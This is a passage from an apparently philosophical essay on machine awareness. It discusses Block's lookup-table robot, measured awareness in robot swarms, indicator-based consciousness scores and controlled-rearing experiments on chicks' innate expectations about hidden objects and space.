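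The table contains every possible series, so the robot always has a response. It can still hit something that its sensor doesn't register. If a hole in the floor produces the same readings as solid floor, both lead to the same entry. But if the sensor is good enough and the team has chosen every command well, the robot never hits an obstacle that it could have avoided.

### Replies to Block

The most obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block mentions an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations in an hour, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that the machine would need an answer at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ possible points in a conversation, and says that a robot's table would be far larger. After 77 steps, even the simple rangefinder robot's table would have more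 entries than the observable universe has cubic Planck lengths, a unit of volume vastly smaller than an atom. McDermott puts that number at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence were just the capacity to respond sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, whatever the laws of physics allowed. He adds that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, which would leave room for the tape.

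This is a good defence of his point about the concept, but success is still some evidence. A real robot that avoids obstacles for an hour in unfamiliar rooms cannot be using a complete table. It must treat many different series of readings alike, as the mapping robot does when it reduces thousands of scans to one position for a chair. The programmers could shrink the table by leaving out series they thought could never happen, but then the robot could meet something unforeseen.

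Dennett raised a related objection when Block presented an earlier version of the paper in 1978. He suggested that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without exponential growth in the amount of searching. Block replied that this concedes his main point, since it sets a condition on how the machine works inside. He also thought the condition was hard to state fairly. Some version of his machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, but people might not meet it if they have to avoid that growth altogether. Block also gave the example of a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. It might need no growing search, yet he doubted it would be intelligent, though he admitted that he had not fully argued the case.

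Another reply, which Block accepts, is that the intelligence belongs to whoever compiled the table. If the conversation machine makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of it. Block denies that every machine's intelligence therefore belongs to its designers, because a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even if people had supplied the methods. Similarly, the engineers who wrote the chair robot's planner did not work out its route around this particular chair.

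In a footnote, Block goes further and says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no compilers to credit. He ultimately objects to the machine because its processing is so simple.

McDermott questions whether that is enough to rule out intelligence. Programmers sometimes speed up a program by writing out the repeated steps of a loop in full. McDermott argues that a long series of such changes, none of which affects behaviour, could turn an accurate computer model of a person's mind into the lookup table for an hour's conversation. If the model had thoughts, it is hard to say which change removed them. His argument assumes that a program could model everything about the mind except perhaps experience. He doesn't claim that every lookup table would have thoughts.

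The same series of changes could turn the chair robot's mapping program into a table. There may be no single step at which its world model disappears, but I think there is still a real difference between the mapping program and the table. In the mapping program, an engineer can change the chair's one stored position, and the planner will use the new position in every later route. The table robot stores nothing about the chair alone, so the engineer would have to replace its whole record of readings with the one that a chair in the new place would have produced.

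### What failure and success can establish

Block's robot shows that a machine can succeed and still lack awareness, at least in the more demanding senses. It has functional awareness because it uses its readings to reach its goal, and it would be more reliable than Shakey or any of the driverless cars. But it has no world model, since no part of its record stands for the chair and it never works out what would happen. It also does no reasoning, so it doesn't meet Block's later conditions for access consciousness, and its success is no reason to think it has experiences.

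R1 fails badly, but unlike Block's robot, it stores the bomb's position as a separate fact and uses such facts to plan. It fails because it misses one consequence of its plan, which is very different from having no awareness of the room.

Changing a robot's goal would therefore reveal more about how it chooses its commands than adding another obstacle would. If the designers asked R1 to keep away from the bomb instead of fetching the battery, it could use the same stored position in a new plan. The table robot's commands all serve one goal, so sending it to a different door would take another table of the same size. A large enough team could supply that table too, and then the only way to tell how the robot was choosing its commands would be to examine its program.

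## A robot swarm whose awareness was measured

Researchers can find out what a robot does with the information it stores by changing its goal, or by changing the information and seeing how well it does the same job. Lee, Meertens and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *A Framework for the Examination of Awareness in Artificial Systems*. They used a robot swarm, a group of robots that each follow simple rules and interact with whatever is near them. The swarm's job was intralogistics, the moving and storing of goods within a single site such as a warehouse.

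### Quadrants, exact places and faults

Meertens and colleagues, two of whom worked on the experiment, summarise its design. One variable was spatial awareness. The robots knew either which quadrant of the area a box was in or exactly where it was. The other was bodily awareness, and here the robots could either detect a fault or diagnose it. Two levels of each make four possible combinations:

| | Detects a fault | Diagnoses a fault |
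|---|---|---|
| Knows the box's quadrant | Least information | More about faults |
| Knows the box's exact place | More about boxes | Most information |

The team measured how efficiently the swarm did its work, and the combination with the most information was not the most efficient. Meertens and colleagues give no figures in their summary and don't mention whether the robots were physical or simulated, so it's hard to judge how big the effect was or whether it would occur in a real warehouse.

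They conclude only that more information doesn't necessarily improve performance. This could happen in several ways, and the two given here are guesses. Diagnosing faults may take more time than it saves. If a diagnosis takes 30 seconds and saves 80 seconds in one fault out of four, the average saving is 20 seconds, so the swarm loses 10 seconds per fault. Exact positions could also do harm if several robots headed for the same box and got in each other's way, while robots that knew only the quadrant spread out to search.

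Efficiency is a poor measure of awareness, because by that measure telling a robot less could make it more aware. A driver who stops to work out why her engine is rattling may get home later than one who ignores the noise, but she isn't less aware of her car. Similarly, the robots with exact positions and diagnoses probably had the most functional awareness but gained less from it.

Lee and colleagues assumed that the swarm was aware and asked what difference this made to its work. In a later paper, *Just aware enough*, Meertens and colleagues try to provide a method for establishing whether a machine is aware in the first place.

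### A test battery for the robot with the chair

For Meertens and colleagues, an ability has to work reliably across different conditions, and its successes must not be coincidences.

Some arithmetic shows why one good run proves little. A robot that gets past a chair 70% of the time has a 70% chance of passing a single trial, but its chance of passing ten in a row is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03.

Ten successes are therefore fairly good evidence that the robot succeeds more than 70% of the time in those conditions. But if the chair stood in the same place every time, the robot might only be replaying a path that happens to miss it, so the testers have to move the chair between trials.

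Meertens and colleagues group abilities under five provisional dimensions: spatial, temporal, self-awareness, metacognitive and agentive. Self-awareness here means only monitoring one's own physical condition, and metacognitive awareness means monitoring one's own processing. They deliberately leave the choice of tasks to whoever is testing a particular machine. For the mapping robot, a battery might look like this:

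| Dimension | Possible tests |
|---|---|
| Spatial | Reach the door in several rooms, after somebody has moved the chair or blocked the usual route |
| Temporal | Cross behind a person who is walking through the room, at various speeds |
| Self-awareness | Compensate for a slipping wheel or a partly covered scanner |
| Metacognitive | Slow down or scan again when its estimate of its own position becomes uncertain |
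| Agentive | Judge which gaps it can fit through, before and after somebody attaches a wide tray |

Testers would score each ability on several measures. Reliability is consistency from trial to trial. Robustness is how well the robot maintains its performance when testers degrade something, for instance by adding noise to the scanner. Flexibility is success in conditions the robot hasn't encountered before, such as a room with a ramp in it.

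The robot with the chair would probably do well on the spatial tests and badly on the temporal ones, because its filter assumes that landmarks stay put. The filter also computes how uncertain the robot's position is, but the robot passes the metacognitive test only if another program uses that number to slow the wheels. If the engineers wrote the robot's width into the planner as a constant, the robot will get stuck as soon as it carries the tray.

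These results form a profile with high and low points. Meertens and colleagues prefer this to a single score because they also want to compare very different machines, such as a delivery swarm and a network that classifies medical images. A profile also shows how far a gap in a machine's awareness extends, which was left unclear after the crash in Tempe. A robot that fails only when people are moving has a different problem from one that fails whenever the light changes.

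Block's table robot exposes a weakness in the method. Because the tests assess behaviour, that robot would pass every test for which its table had suitable commands. Meertens and colleagues accept that their method is close to behaviourism in this way, but defend it as a way to avoid deciding in advance which mechanisms awareness needs. They also allow that experimenters can switch particular abilities on and off to see what each contributes. With the mapping robot, an engineer could stop the map from updating while the scanner kept running, then check which tests the robot began to fail. This check couldn't be run on the table robot, because it has no separate map.

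### Endsley's levels and the question of whose awareness

Endsley's levels of perceiving, comprehending and projecting describe how fully a system processes its information, while the five dimensions describe what the information is about, so the two schemes can be combined. In the swarm, detecting a fault corresponds roughly to Endsley's first level and diagnosing it to her second. Knowing a box's quadrant and knowing its exact location both belong to the first level and differ only in precision.

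Endsley's idea became influential in aviation, where it describes how team members maintain a shared understanding of their situation. This use doesn't require claiming that the team has a mind. But when people and robots work together, it can be unclear whose awareness a researcher has measured.

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) measures the awareness of the swarm's human operator. Twenty simulated robots search for a target among fixed and moving hazards that can disable them. The robots can find the target without help, but the operator, watching on a tablet, is responsible for keeping them out of danger. The study lists six kinds of information the operator needs, including how the robots are moving, which ones are lost and which are trapped. An operator could score well on all six even if each robot detected only the obstacle in front of it.

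Jones and Hauert (2024), in *Distributed Spatial Awareness for Robot Swarms*, ascribe awareness to the robots. For them, a robot has spatial awareness if it knows its own location relative to the whole swarm. No central computer tells it this. The robots observe one another at close range and pass messages between neighbours, and each robot uses the messages to revise its estimate. For example, a robot's own movements might put it 4.0 m along a line, while a message from a neighbour implies 4.4 m. If the robot's own figure has three times the variance of the neighbour's, the neighbour's gets three times the weight:

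(1 × 4.0 + 3 × 4.4) / 4 = 4.3 m.

As the robots move and exchange more messages, their estimates come to share a single frame of reference. In simulation, Jones and Hauert used this to make a swarm arrange itself into shapes.

The shared frame exists only because the robots communicate, so testing one robot in an empty room would miss it. Meertens and colleagues therefore want evaluators to start out neutral about whether to test the individual or the group. That is sensible advice for the swarm, though it leaves open whether "the swarm is aware of the box" is more than a summary of what its members do.

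### The "Awareness Inside" projects

According to Della Santina and colleagues, the European call for proposals behind the "Awareness Inside" projects challenged researchers in June 2021 to define and achieve "true awareness" and to go beyond perception of surroundings.

EMERGE, a funded project that involved several people who worked on the swarm experiment, looks for awareness in groups of very simple machines. It treats awareness as having spatial, temporal, bodily and metacognitive aspects, each of which can be present to a different degree, so *Just aware enough* clearly develops the same approach. SYMBIOTIK, which designs displays for people who make decisions under pressure, calls awareness a latent property of a properly organised system and stresses its social side. CAVAA holds that awareness helps a creature survive in a world where much of what matters is hidden, and defines it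 as "the acuity of experience of the conscious scene".

The same swarm storing the same boxes could count as aware under EMERGE's definition but not under CAVAA's, because EMERGE's doesn't require experience and CAVAA's explicitly mentions it. More trials with boxes would not resolve this difference. The call also suggested that robots which appear "aware" could help to win people's trust. This is a separate aim, because fitting a robot with a head that turns towards whoever is speaking can make it look attentive.

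### Does the definition admit a thermostat?

A thermostat takes in information about a room and uses it to reach a goal. Critics can say that if this is enough for awareness, the word is no longer useful.

McCarthy, who helped to name the frame problem, went further. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs. His example turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when it is a degree too hot, and otherwise does nothing. McCarthy said it could have only three beliefs, which are that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. McCarthy admitted that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. Ascribing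 them becomes useful when a machine's workings are too complicated to follow in detail, and the thermostat is a simple case for trying out the idea.

The argument works better for the robot with the chair. Saying "it believes the chair is by the door" helps an observer predict which routes the robot will plan from anywhere in the room, and helps a technician know which stored position to check after a crash. But usefulness to an observer is a weak condition, and meeting it doesn't show whether the robot experiences anything.

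Meertens and colleagues don't want to count a thermostat as aware. They say it lacks the kind of ability that awareness requires, because it can't adapt its response, generalise across conditions or combine temperature with other information. The second objection seems unfair, since the same thermostat works in a kitchen or a bedroom, in January or in April. The other two are sound, but an engineer could answer both by adding a motion sensor and a program that learns when the house is usually empty. It would be odd if these additions turned something wholly unaware into something aware.

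Their better reply is that awareness comes in degrees. McCarthy's thermostat even has an internal state. If the owner sets it to 20 degrees, then at exactly 20 the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too hot. So the thermostat takes in a little information, retains a little of it and uses it to control a single switch. On the definition of functional awareness used here, it has very little awareness, and the definition isn't faulty for giving such a simple device more than none. The drawback is that whether a machine is aware becomes a less interesting question than what it is aware of and how reliably. People who feel that the thermostat has no awareness at all are probably thinking of experience.

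### Lists of indicators

Butlin, Long and colleagues do ask about experience. Their 2023 report, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, and its 2025 journal version identify features that different scientific theories of consciousness treat as important. The 2023 list has 14 of these features, called indicators. The more of them a system has, the better a candidate it is for consciousness, though no particular number is decisive. The method assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness.

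The robot with the chair would meet some of the indicators on the list. One is recurrence, in which a process feeds its results back into itself. The Kalman filter does this whenever it starts from its previous estimate. Another is using a model of how the system's own actions change its sensory input in perception or control. The filter has such a model, which it uses to predict the measured distance to the chair leg after the robot drives forward. It then corrects its estimate using the difference between prediction and measurement, which at least resembles predictive coding, another indicator on the list.

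The robot would fail most of the remaining indicators. It has no limited-capacity workspace that broadcasts its contents to all its other programs, and no model of its own attention. It would also fail the indicator for agency, which involves learning from feedback, because its rules are fixed. Fixed rules don't explain the missing workspace, since a programmer could write one in advance.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, object that many theorists reject computational functionalism, so a list built on it can't speak to them. They sort 37 indicators into five levels, according to what different theories think consciousness depends on:

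1. Behaviour
2. Computation
3. The physical causes and effects inside the system
4. The organisation of a living body that has to keep itself going
5. The relation between a body and its environment

For each level, they calculate the probability p that the system has the organisation which theories at that level consider sufficient. Then they weight each level by w, the probability that it is the one that matters, and add up:

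overall probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅.

### How a fly gets 0.913

They give a fly, one of their examples, all six indicators at the fourth level, including regulating its internal state and sensing its own energy, and most of those at the fifth. It gets four of seven at the second level, for integrating information, recurrent processing, a world model of sorts and selective attention. It has no model of itself. The fly scores 0.913 when all five levels have equal weight. Its score falls to 0.841 if behaviour and computation get 40% of the weight each, and rises to 0.976 if the last two levels get 40% each.

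Chandaria and colleagues call the pattern of indicators behind these numbers "fabricated" and use it to show how the calculation behaves, so the numbers are not estimates of the chance that flies are conscious. They give the thermostat two indicators "with considerable charity", for scaling its responses and for a sort of self-regulation, and it scores 0.000 under every weighting they try.

The fly does so well partly because the levels are linked. By default, the model assumes that a system with the right organisation at one level has an 80% chance of having it at the level above in the list, and that a system without it has a 20% chance. They chose a figure below 100% because of patients with complete locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can't move at all, and so have the right computation without any of the behaviour. If the fly certainly qualifies at level 4, then before anyone looks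 for signs at the next two levels, its probabilities there are

level 3: 0.8

level 2: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Evidence travels less well in the other direction. If the starting probability for level 5 is 10%, a system that certainly qualifies at level 4 has a probability of only

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

at level 5. Chandaria and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the way the coarser levels depend on the finer ones. With the default links, however, it comes from the low starting probability. If that were 50%, the answer would be 0.8 in both directions. Someone who finds the fly's score too high, or a robot's too low, can reasonably dispute the starting point as well as the evidence.

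Chandaria and colleagues don't score a mapping robot, but their treatment of other machines suggests how it would score. At level 2, it has a world model, integrates information from its wheels and scanner, and uses a recurrent filter. It probably scores nothing at level 3. The optimist about language models in their example concedes that level entirely, because the physical workings of an ordinary computer differ in structure from the program it runs, and the robot has the same sort of computer. A battery gauge might count as sensing its own physical state at level 4, but nothing is at stake for the robot if the battery runs down. The robot should do better at level 5, where a language model scores almost nothing, because the robot has a body and its readings change as it moves.

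Chandaria and colleagues say that an indicator which can't apply to a system should leave that system's probability unchanged, so a robot without a speech program shouldn't lose points for silence on the conversational tests at level 1.

All this would probably put the robot above the thermostat and well below the fly. A precise score would depend on disputable choices, such as whether a stored position and heading amount to a model of oneself. The score could also change without any change in how the robot steers. If an engineer moved the robot's program to a chip whose circuits were physically arranged like the program's steps, the robot might earn points at level 3, even though it would take the same route around the chair and get the same results on every test in the battery.

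## What chicks and infants know before experience

Before its first scan, the robot with the chair already assumes that landmarks stay put, because engineers programmed it to. Animals may also start out with assumptions about the world. To find out, researchers need to know everything an animal has seen before they test it. They can't ethically control a baby's experience that closely, but they can control that of domestic chicks, which see, walk and feed themselves soon after hatching. In a controlled-rearing experiment, researchers hatch a chick in the dark and raise it alone in a chamber where they decide what it sees.

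The tests rely on imprinting. A young chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous thing it encounters, normally its mother, and tries to stay near it. In a bare chamber, that thing might be a ball or a shape on a monitor. A chick that loses sight of the object will look for it.

### Objects behind screens

Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, raised each chick with a small object. The chicks got used to rejoining it after it disappeared behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the object disappeared and the two screens differed in height, width or slant. The chicks consistently chose the screen that could have concealed the object, even those that had never been able to touch or peck it. They had seen the object disappear during practice, but because the practice screens were identical, they had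 little chance to learn which sizes could hide it.

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) removed even that practice. Object permanence is the expectation that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. For four days, eight chicks saw only a red three-lobed shape moving around a virtual room, with nothing it could go behind. Their food was loose grain, because a heap of grain doesn't hold together as an object does.

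The tests began on the fifth day. Whenever a chick walked up to the shape, two screens rose from the floor of the virtual room. In some trials, the shape then moved behind one of them. In others, a screen slid to the middle, covered the shape, and slid back with the shape still behind it. The shape stayed hidden for two minutes. Each chick completed an average of about 1,350 trials. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time by the screen hiding the shape when the shape had moved, and seven of the eight did so when the screen had moved. By the second minute, the preference was weak.

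In a second experiment, four chicks saw a normal world and four saw an impossible one, where a shape that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind the other. The chicks watched thousands of these events over four days. In the test, the screens never dropped, so nothing showed where the shape was. All eight chicks, including those from the impossible world, spent more time by the screen that the shape had gone behind.

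Four chicks is a small group, although each completed well over a thousand trials. The trials also don't rule out a simpler explanation. The last movement before every search was at the "correct" screen, so a chick could pass by going wherever something had last moved. This rule doesn't so easily explain why Chiandetti and Vallortigara's chicks chose a screen of the right size.

Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and withstands contrary evidence. The impossible world was perfectly predictable, yet the chicks did not learn to go to the other screen. The chair robot's filter would likewise keep treating chairs as static however often somebody pushed one. But experience can affect a chick's expectation. Chicks raised with objects that jump from place to place in full view do worse on later object permanence tests.

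Chicks can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to what they know about objects. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995), in *Detour behaviour in the domestic chick*, found that chicks went to the correct screen for a hidden ball they had imprinted on, but searched at random for a hidden mealworm. When a cagemate was present, they used the direction the worm had gone. An experimenter who tested only lone chicks with worms might have concluded that chicks can't keep track of hidden things at all.

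### Why infants are weaker evidence

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought human infants lacked object permanence until they were eight or nine months old, because younger infants don't search for hidden objects. Later researchers used easier reaching tasks, or measured how long infants looked at a scene, and found signs of object permanence within the first few months. But a three-month-old has already seen many things disappear and come back.

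The visual cliff has the same problem. In 1960, the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described a glass-topped table with a board across the middle. On one side a patterned surface lay directly under the glass, and on the other it lay far below. They tested infants aged 6 to 14 months, whose mothers called to them from each side in turn. Of the 27 who left the board, only three crawled out over the apparent drop. Chicks less than a day old always got off on the shallow side.

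The infants had to be old enough to crawl, so they had spent at least half a year looking at near and distant things and had some practice moving around. They might have learned to see the drop, or to be wary of it. The chicks had far less time to learn either.

*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) supports the idea that infants learn to perceive depth. The researchers trained networks on images in stages modelled on an infant's visual development, and the networks behaved like infants on a simulated visual cliff. A comparison network trained without the normal developmental order failed to judge which things were nearer. This is evidence that a system can learn depth from roughly what babies see, but not that babies learn it that way.

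Some abilities may not be present in humans at birth. In one test, infants look at a rod whose middle is hidden by a box until they lose interest. They then see either a complete rod or two separate pieces. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, so those who had taken the rod to be whole should look longer at the pieces. Slater and colleagues (1996) report that two-month-olds showed no preference in one study but clearly perceived a single rod when the box was shorter, so the ability may have been just emerging at that age.

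Children who gain their sight late provide better evidence about humans. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, mention a study of children aged 8 to 16 who had been blind from an early age. As soon as they could see, they were subject to the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal bars drawn across converging lines appear to differ in length. They had years of experience handling objects, but had hardly ever seen lines converge.

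### The core knowledge thesis

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has given the best-known account of what humans start with. *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke et al., 1994) explores the thesis that common-sense knowledge of objects develops around a few constant principles, which guide even the earliest reasoning. On this view, children add to the principles as they learn but don't have to replace them. *BabyVision* (2026), a test of visual reasoning for AI models, summarises her proposal as innate systems for objects, space, number and agents.

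Versace and Vallortigara review much of the evidence for such systems in chicks and infants. The table combines this evidence with limits other researchers have found.

| System | What it covers | An example | A limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things persist, move along connected paths and can't fit behind something too small | Chicks choose a screen big enough to hide the object | Infants don't seem to represent an object's absence spontaneously |
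| Space | The distances and left–right arrangement of surfaces | Chicks use a room's shape to find a corner | Young children may ignore useful landmarks |
| Number | Roughly how many things there are | Newborn babies match 4 to 18 objects with the same number of sounds | It gives rough quantities, not exact counting |
| Agents | Things that move by themselves | Chicks prefer objects that start moving without a push | A simple preference could explain the choice |

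The number system also works on hidden objects. In one experiment, chicks saw four objects they had imprinted on disappear behind one screen and one disappear behind another. They then watched some of the objects move from one screen to the other. If two moved from the group of four, for example, the screens then hid two and three. The chicks went to the screen that now hid more objects.

Versace and Vallortigara distinguish expectations about the world from a tendency to approach certain things. Most of the evidence about agents concerns the tendency to approach. In *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*, Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara tested chicks that had no visual experience. The chicks preferred an object that moved by itself to one that moved when something hit it. They therefore responded to a difference that Shakey's model had no term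 for, but they could have done so without any idea of what an agent is.

### What a network can learn from a chick's experience

Networks that recognise objects have usually needed thousands or millions of labelled pictures, whereas a chick can learn to recognise an object even if it has never seen another. This might suggest that chicks have built-in knowledge that networks lack. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has tested this idea by giving networks a simulation of what chicks see.

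Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, began with chicks that had spent their first week with a single object turning through only 60 degrees. In their second week, the chicks could recognise it from 11 new ranges of view. The researchers built a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber and recorded 80,000 images from a camera on a virtual animal's head, equivalent to just over two hours of looking around at ten images a second. Without programming in any knowledge of objects or space, they then trained transformers to give similar internal codes to images from the same 300 milliseconds and different codes to images from other moments.

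All of these networks recognised the object from new views at least as well as the chicks, though the smallest did worse than the larger ones. However, to get an answer from a network, the researchers had to train a final layer with labels, usually for 11 of the 12 ranges of view. With labels for only one range, the networks still did about as well as the chicks, and a version without labels did better than chance. The networks also had no control over their visual input, whereas a chick can walk around its chamber and choose where to look.

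These results weaken the argument that chicks must have built-in knowledge because they learn from so little experience. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, assuming ten a second and twelve hours awake. By that count, even a day-old chick on the visual cliff could have learned a good deal if it had spent the day in the light.

But recognising an object is different from expecting it to persist when hidden. In the impossible world, the shape reappeared behind the other screen every time, so a network that learned only from what it saw there should have learned to expect this, but the chicks didn't. Wood and colleagues therefore suggest that the expectation that hidden objects persist comes from brain activity before hatching. Before an animal can see, bursts of activity called retinal waves spread across its retinas. Each wave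 is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does, so the developing brain might learn from the waves that objects move continuously.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested part of this idea by training transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves, using settings based on recordings from chicks. The networks developed three features of newborn visual systems. Their early layers became sensitive to edges, their later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour, and units in later layers responded to larger areas of the image. None of these features developed when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

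Pandey and colleagues conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system, but their experiment does not establish this. It showed that learning from waves can produce these three features, but not that a chick's brain acquires them in this way. The researchers also supplied the learning rule and the simulated waves, and in a chick, genes presumably help to build the retina that produces real waves. The experiment did not test whether the networks expected hidden objects to persist.

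If the proposal about waves is right, a chick might hatch with an expectation that its brain had learned from signals its own eyes produced in the dark. By the definition used here, the expectation would not be innate, because the chick had learned it, even though it had done so before it had any experience of objects.

### Finding a corner without a map

The reorientation task tests how animals use space, and machines can also do it. An animal sees something hidden in one corner of a rectangular room. The experimenter turns the animal around in the dark until it is disoriented, then lets it search. If the correct corner has a long wall to the right of a short one, so does the diagonally opposite corner. An animal that relies only on the room's shape should therefore search both corners equally often. Searching the opposite corner is called a rotational error.

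Ken Cheng first found this pattern in rats, and Linda Hermer and Spelke found it in young children. According to *The hippocampus is not a geometric module*, both groups made rotational errors even when landmarks could have shown them the right corner. Adults used the landmarks. *Distinct and combined responses to environmental geometry and features* reports that 11 rats and 10 chicks in a plain black arena favoured the two matching corners but did not reliably prefer the correct one.

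Chicks don't seem to need experience of corners to find their way by a room's shape. Chiandetti, Spelke and Vallortigara report in *Inexperienced newborn chicks use geometry to spontaneously reorient* that newly hatched chicks that had never been in a space with a distinctive shape used distances and directions to find their way back to an imprinted object. In other experiments, chicks reared in round cages and chicks reared in rectangular ones could both use a room's shape. In *Experience and geometry*, Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2010) say that rearing might still affect whether chicks follow the shape or the landmarks when the two conflict.

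One explanation is that animals have an innate "geometric module", which records the shape of the room and compares it with what they see. *Reorientation without Representation*, a textbook chapter on LibreTexts, describes a 1998 experiment in which the roboticists Henrik Lund and Orazio Miglino tested whether a robot could make the same errors without such a record. They used the Khepera, a small round robot with two wheels and eight sensors that detect nearby obstacles. Its only controls were connections from sensors to motors, each with a strength, or weight.

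Lund and Miglino set the weights by artificial evolution, a method that Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano later described in a book. They scored different sets of weights by how close each brought the robot to the goal, kept the best, changed them at random and repeated the process. After 30 generations, the robot reached the correct corner in 41% of trials and the opposite corner in another 41%, much as rats do.

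The robot curves gently left whenever it senses nothing. From each of the eight starting positions in the experiment, this takes it to a long wall. It turns left there and follows the wall on its right until it stops in a corner. If the long walls are on the north and south sides, a robot that meets the north wall turns west and stops in the north-west corner, while one that meets the south wall turns east and stops in the south-east corner. These corners are diagonally opposite, so the robot makes rotational errors without storing the room's shape or even the location of the goal.

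This solution depends on the room's size, and the robot did worse in a slightly different arena. Nolfi evolved robots for 500 generations in arenas of various sizes and got a more general solution. His robots first went to a corner and turned away from it at an angle. Whether they then sensed a wall on their left or right depended on whether that wall was long or short, so they could follow a long wall without storing its length. The LEGO robot antiSLAM, built from layers like those of Brooks's robots, also made rotational errors. It could use lights as landmarks too.

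Rotational errors alone are therefore poor evidence that an animal has an innate map of the room. The animal's path might reveal more, because a robot that always curves left reaches the corner by a distinctive route. But according to the LibreTexts chapter, studies of reorientation rarely report paths.

Changing the goal can also distinguish the explanations. In the experiment with 11 rats and 10 chicks, the correct corner varied from trial to trial. Lund and Miglino's robot would have kept going to the same two corners, because evolution had fixed its goal in the weights. The chicks must have retained something about where the target had been, so they had an internal state that the robot lacked.

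That state could be simpler than a map of the whole room. A chick could remember only that the target was where a long wall met a short one on its left. Kelly, Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2010), in *Re-orienting in space*, trained chicks and pigeons to find food in two matching corners of a rectangle, then tested them in an L-shaped arena. The chicks relied mainly on how the walls were arranged at a corner, while the pigeons relied on lines running through the middle of the arena's shape.

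### Expectations present before learning from the world

The chick experiments support a short list of expectations that chicks have before they can learn them from their surroundings:

- An object that goes out of sight is still somewhere, normally behind whatever hid it.
- A screen can't completely hide something too big for it.
- The lengths of the walls and their left–right order can identify a place.
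- If more objects have gone behind one screen than another, there are more to find there.

Chicks also approach things that move by themselves, though this may be only a preference. What humans know before experience is less certain. Newborns match objects with sounds by number, which is good evidence for an early sense of number, but most of the other evidence comes from infants who already had weeks or months to learn.

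An "expectation" here means that a chick acts as if something were true. The chick's brain might store the expectation as a description of the world, or its connections might produce the right action without one, as in Lund and Miglino's robot. None of these experiments tested whether a chick experiences anything while it waits beside the screen.

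## Whether it matters that a programmer wrote the rules

A programmer could give a robot much the same expectation about hidden objects that newly hatched chicks seem to have. The rule might be:

*If a tracked object disappears at the edge of something solid, keep it in the model, just behind that edge, until a scan of the space finds it empty.*

When a ball rolls behind the left of two screens, a chick that has imprinted on the ball goes to that screen. A robot programmed with the rule that hidden things persist and the goal of reaching the ball does the same. Neither had to watch balls disappear and come back to learn that hidden things persist. Even so, many people would say that the chick expects to find the ball there and that the robot is only following an instruction.

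Someone could have several reasons for treating a chick's innate expectation differently from a robot's programmed rule. Evolution presumably produced the chick's expectation, whereas a person wrote the robot's rule. The rule may seem to be the programmer's knowledge rather than the robot's. The robot's symbols may mean nothing to it, and it may be unable to give up a false rule. Some of these objections also apply to the chick.

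### Hooves, fins and a camera

The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that the mind supplies the forms of space, time and causation. People do not learn them from experience, because without them there would be no experience to learn from. In *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued that these forms evolved. A fish's fin suits water before the fish hatches, and Lorenz thought that the brain fits the world for the same reason. He called the brain's built-in assumptions "inherited working hypotheses".

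An assumption of this kind is a priori for the individual, which has it before any experience, but in a sense a posteriori for the species, because it evolved as earlier generations coped with the world. In the chick's case, the idea would be that birds whose brains lost track of a hidden mother left fewer descendants. Lorenz does not mean that some ancestor learned the assumption and passed it on.

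The robot's rule also comes from the world, through a programmer who has learned that things still exist when hidden. In both cases the individual starts out with information that it did not gather. Lorenz himself explains his view with an artefact, the Leica camera. The camera exists before every picture it takes and determines what form the pictures can have, but nobody would have designed it without a long history of photography. If a camera can illustrate what is a priori in the human mind, there seems to be little reason to treat a robot's rule as completely different.

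Evolved and programmed rules can differ in how much testing they have had. Natural selection tests a trait over many generations of animals, while a programmer can write a rule that nobody has tried, as Uber's engineers may have done when they made their car discard an object's tracking history. A programmed rule may therefore deserve less trust at first, but this is a difference of degree, because engineers can test a rule for as long as they like.

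A chick's expectation and a robot's rule also differ as evidence. Lorenz argues that when very different species cope with the same regularity by different means, this strengthens the case that the regularity is real, just as a judge believes several independent witnesses more than one. The chick's expectation adds independent evidence of the regularity, but the robot's rule does not, because it repeats what a person already believed.

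The programmer understands what the robot's rule is for, whereas natural selection, which produced the chick's expectation, has no understanding. This difference in principle doesn't show that the chick understands its expectation any better than the robot understands its rule.

### Swampman and the evolved robot

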